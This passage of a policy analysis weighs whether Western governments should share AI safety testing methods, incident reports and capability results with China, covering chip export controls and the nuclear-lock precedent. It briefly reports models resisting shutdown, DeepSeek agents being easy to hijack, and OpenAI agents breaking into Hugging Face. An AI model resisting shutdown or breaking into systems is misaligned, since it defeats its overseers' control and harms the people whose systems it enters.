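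The danger comes mostly from sharing the tasks, the answers and the prompts that draw out a model's abilities. A rule that testers must report the number of attempts does not help a weapons designer. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. That is a good reason to withhold a new way of getting a model to attack software, but it hardly applies to reporting rules that Western institutes have already published.

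McGuire says any agreement that limited China's AI would be impossible to verify, and he expects Beijing to break it. He is right to worry about unreleased models and military uses, but his claim is too broad for open-weight models, because a Western laboratory can download the model and repeat the Chinese test.

Checking Chinese testers' claims against the models themselves depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* described China as moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, although the export rules that Beijing drafted in October would exempt published weights. If the best models become closed, Western governments will have more reason to ask for access and fewer ways to check what Chinese testers tell them.

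**Talks could slow the West alone.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes him, proposed that the two governments discuss moderating the speed of AI development. Bessent's objection is strong against a pause that only one side observes, but weak against exchanging test methods. The dialogue he described in November includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

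The Center for American Progress also notes that the US government's release reviews cover American models but exempt Chinese open-weight ones. Domestic policy therefore already imposes a one-sided delay on American companies.

A more realistic danger is that officials will soften an unwelcome finding or postpone a restriction to protect the talks. The Trump administration has already held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing. Testing bodies could guard against this by committing to publication dates before they know the results.

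**Testing with allies may be enough.** Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the greatest risks of Chinese AI come from the party-state that shapes and uses it. Remler calls China's AI governance an instrument of political control that does not pursue safety in the Western sense. He recommends:

- publishing a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release;
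- setting up a classified programme at the Energy Department to attack and test Chinese models;
- holding monthly meetings with a core group of allies to share information.

He also wants testers to ask what a Chinese model can do rather than how far it trails an American one.

Remler's description of Chinese governance fits the compulsory content test well, but it fits less well with Shanghai AI Laboratory's biology and cyber tests or with the account of models resisting shutdown that TC260 published three months after his report. His evidence that DeepSeek agents are easy to hijack comes from a 2025 model, and CAISI later found GLM-5.2 much more resistant to hijacking.

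Western governments should do most of what he recommends whether or not they talk to Beijing. But a 72-hour deadline would allow only a shallow first test, because long agent tests and human grading take time. Allied testing also cannot catch a dangerous open-weight model before its developer publishes it.

### Chips for safety

Much of the dispute about engagement is about export controls on AI chips. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes him calling the controls "an act of aggression" that failed to stop China from building powerful AI.

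In a debate with McGuire on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby argued that Washington had to choose in 2022 between treating China as the main threat and recruiting it to keep AI away from terrorists and rogue states. He said Washington gave up the second option by restricting chips.

McGuire would tighten the controls. He estimates China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and he thinks closing the loopholes could extend the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, Beijing would then fear American models enough to accept limits on both sides, and would comply because it expected to be caught if it cheated.

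Singer and Sheehan also reject a chips deal, but they don't make talks conditional on more pressure. Sheehan opposes the deal because he thinks safety work requires sustained effort, and that a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he would walk away.

Each side of the dispute can cite some evidence:

- Beijing used the Geneva talks of 2024 to protest against American restrictions, which supports McGuire. But PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that the Americans brought a complaint of their own, about China's misuse of AI.
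- The two sides kept chip controls out of their September 2026 talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Beijing agreed to an incident channel that month anyway, so it will discuss at least some safety measures without getting chips in return. A channel with no published trigger costs it very little, though.
- Gewirtz says that Chinese regulators have stopped laboratories from buying Nvidia chips, for fear of giving Washington leverage. An analysis from Fudan University adds that American rules requiring exported chips to pass through the United States for testing have raised fears of tampering. Chips may therefore buy less than Mallaby hopes.

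McGuire's history doesn't fully support his strategy of widening the American lead. He points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, then signed two agreements within nine months of it. He attributes the change to the fear both sides felt. That is better evidence for waiting for a crisis, which he considers irresponsible, than for widening the lead. A China that felt far behind might accept limits, or it might cut back on testing to catch up.

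Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Domino Theory, expects public hostility to Chinese AI to make technical talks harder. So far, the talks have continued despite new sanctions and chip rules, but they have produced nothing on testing.

The main problem with trading chips for safety promises is that a Chinese developer could stop testing the day after the chips arrive, and Washington could not take them back. That makes it a bad trade even for someone who thinks the export controls have failed.

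### What Chinese experts doubt

Chinese experts who want talks also question Washington's motives. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the United States asks to discuss shared risks while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, although the two governments had already agreed to a dialogue. Cai Cuihong of Fudan, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, fears that AI security will become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

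Other Chinese commentators are more hostile. In People's Daily Online interviews carried by East View Press, Li Yan, of a state-linked think tank, dismisses talk of a Chinese AI threat as a familiar tactic. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to Soviet decline. McGuire treats this as a reason to expect little from Beijing. The strategists' suspicion of arms control is also reasonable for any country in second place, because a freeze benefits whoever is ahead.

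Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions that many observers took as Beijing's. The first was that the two sides separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second was that the United States prove its rules bind its own companies, for example by investigating Anthropic and requiring outside audits.

The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, because American models face more release restrictions than Chinese ones and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. But Washington has kept the details of its review system secret, so Chinese officials cannot check whether the rules are strict. This verification problem is much like the one McGuire describes.

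Xiao also criticizes her own side. Beijing asks for technical substance but had published no agenda by September, which let the Americans choose most of the subjects. She adds that researchers fear losing future travel and academic contacts if they take part in good faith. Meeting online or in a third country would help, as would written assurances about visas.

Her request that governments avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue is harder to grant. If a government agreed, Beijing could schedule meetings to delay sanctions. Giving the testers their own meeting schedule would avoid that problem.

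Xiao cites one case as proof that cooperation matters. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open model from Z.ai reportedly helped contain them. But anyone can download and use an open model without talking to its developer, so the case is better evidence for open release than for dialogue.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

Several of these writers use the Cold War as a model. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, compares joint red-teaming and incident reporting to American and Soviet work on nuclear safety. The most specific example is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues say the United States shared basic designs for it with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Even McGuire cites the links as a case of rivals cooperating on safety.

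Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not launch a weapon, whatever Moscow's intentions towards them. They would likewise be safer if a Chinese AI laboratory noticed that its next open model could help a terrorist.

RAND also concludes that earlier contact between specialists helped make the Soviet exchange possible, while a lack of contact hindered sharing the technology with China and Pakistan. This is a good reason to meet Chinese testers before there is anything urgent to tell them.

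The comparison fails in at least three ways. Early links were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapon worked, but a detailed hacking test shows how to hack. A government keeps its locked weapons, whereas a developer that publishes a model gives everyone a copy whose safeguards they can remove. The Soviet state owned its weapons and badly wanted to control them, while AI companies make money by releasing models quickly.

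American officials withheld even the locks for nuclear weapons from Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons closer to readiness. RAND similarly worries that making military AI slightly safer could encourage riskier use.

The record with China itself is less encouraging. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts still met at the centre in July 2026. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China began nuclear cooperation as a latecomer eager to learn. Chinese AI developers are not nearly as far behind the Americans, so an exchange in which only one side teaches is unlikely to last.

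### Four options

"Engagement" covers activities with very different risks, so a government can accept some and refuse others.

| Option | Gain for the West | Leakage | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing general methods | Moderate: better Chinese tests and comparable reports | Low; much is already public | Partly, from published test reports |
| Warning of incidents | High in a crisis, small otherwise | Low to moderate; a warning can expose a weakness | Partly; a victim can check a warning, but nobody can prove that no incident occurred |
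| Parallel tests on the same open model | Moderate to high: each side finds what its own methods miss | Low if each side keeps its best prompts private | Yes; either side can repeat the test |
| Sharing dangerous-capability results | Potentially the highest, if they arrive before release | High, especially for cyber | Poorly, unless the weights are open or the developer grants access |

General testing methods are the easiest place to start. Sheehan suggests moving to a more general level whenever a technical discussion becomes too risky, so the two sides can begin with how to organise a test and add detail only where both see a benefit. The gain will be small if the Chinese delegation includes no testers.

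RAND considers incident reporting one of the safer subjects, and the West could learn from discussing it with China, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of reporting. A first exchange could cover an incident that is already public. The Center for American Progress suggests a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, with time for Chinese questions. It quotes Helen Toner, head of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that honestly showing what Americans have observed is a powerful way to influence China.

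Parallel tests offer the best balance of gain and risk, because two laboratories that get different results can compare their settings and rerun the test without trusting each other. Cyber tests should use old challenges with published solutions, so that neither side hands over new attack techniques. These tests will reveal less about the newest abilities, but their main purpose is to compare the testers.

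Sharing dangerous-capability results should be the exception. It is most justified when the model is already public, because attackers may find the capability anyway and defenders need time to prepare. A sender could report that a model crossed an agreed biological threshold without sharing the test transcript. Cyber results are harder to share even in that form. Asia Society notes that Chinese operations against American infrastructure have made the subject especially sensitive. An American official would also have to assume that China's security services will read any result sent to Beijing.
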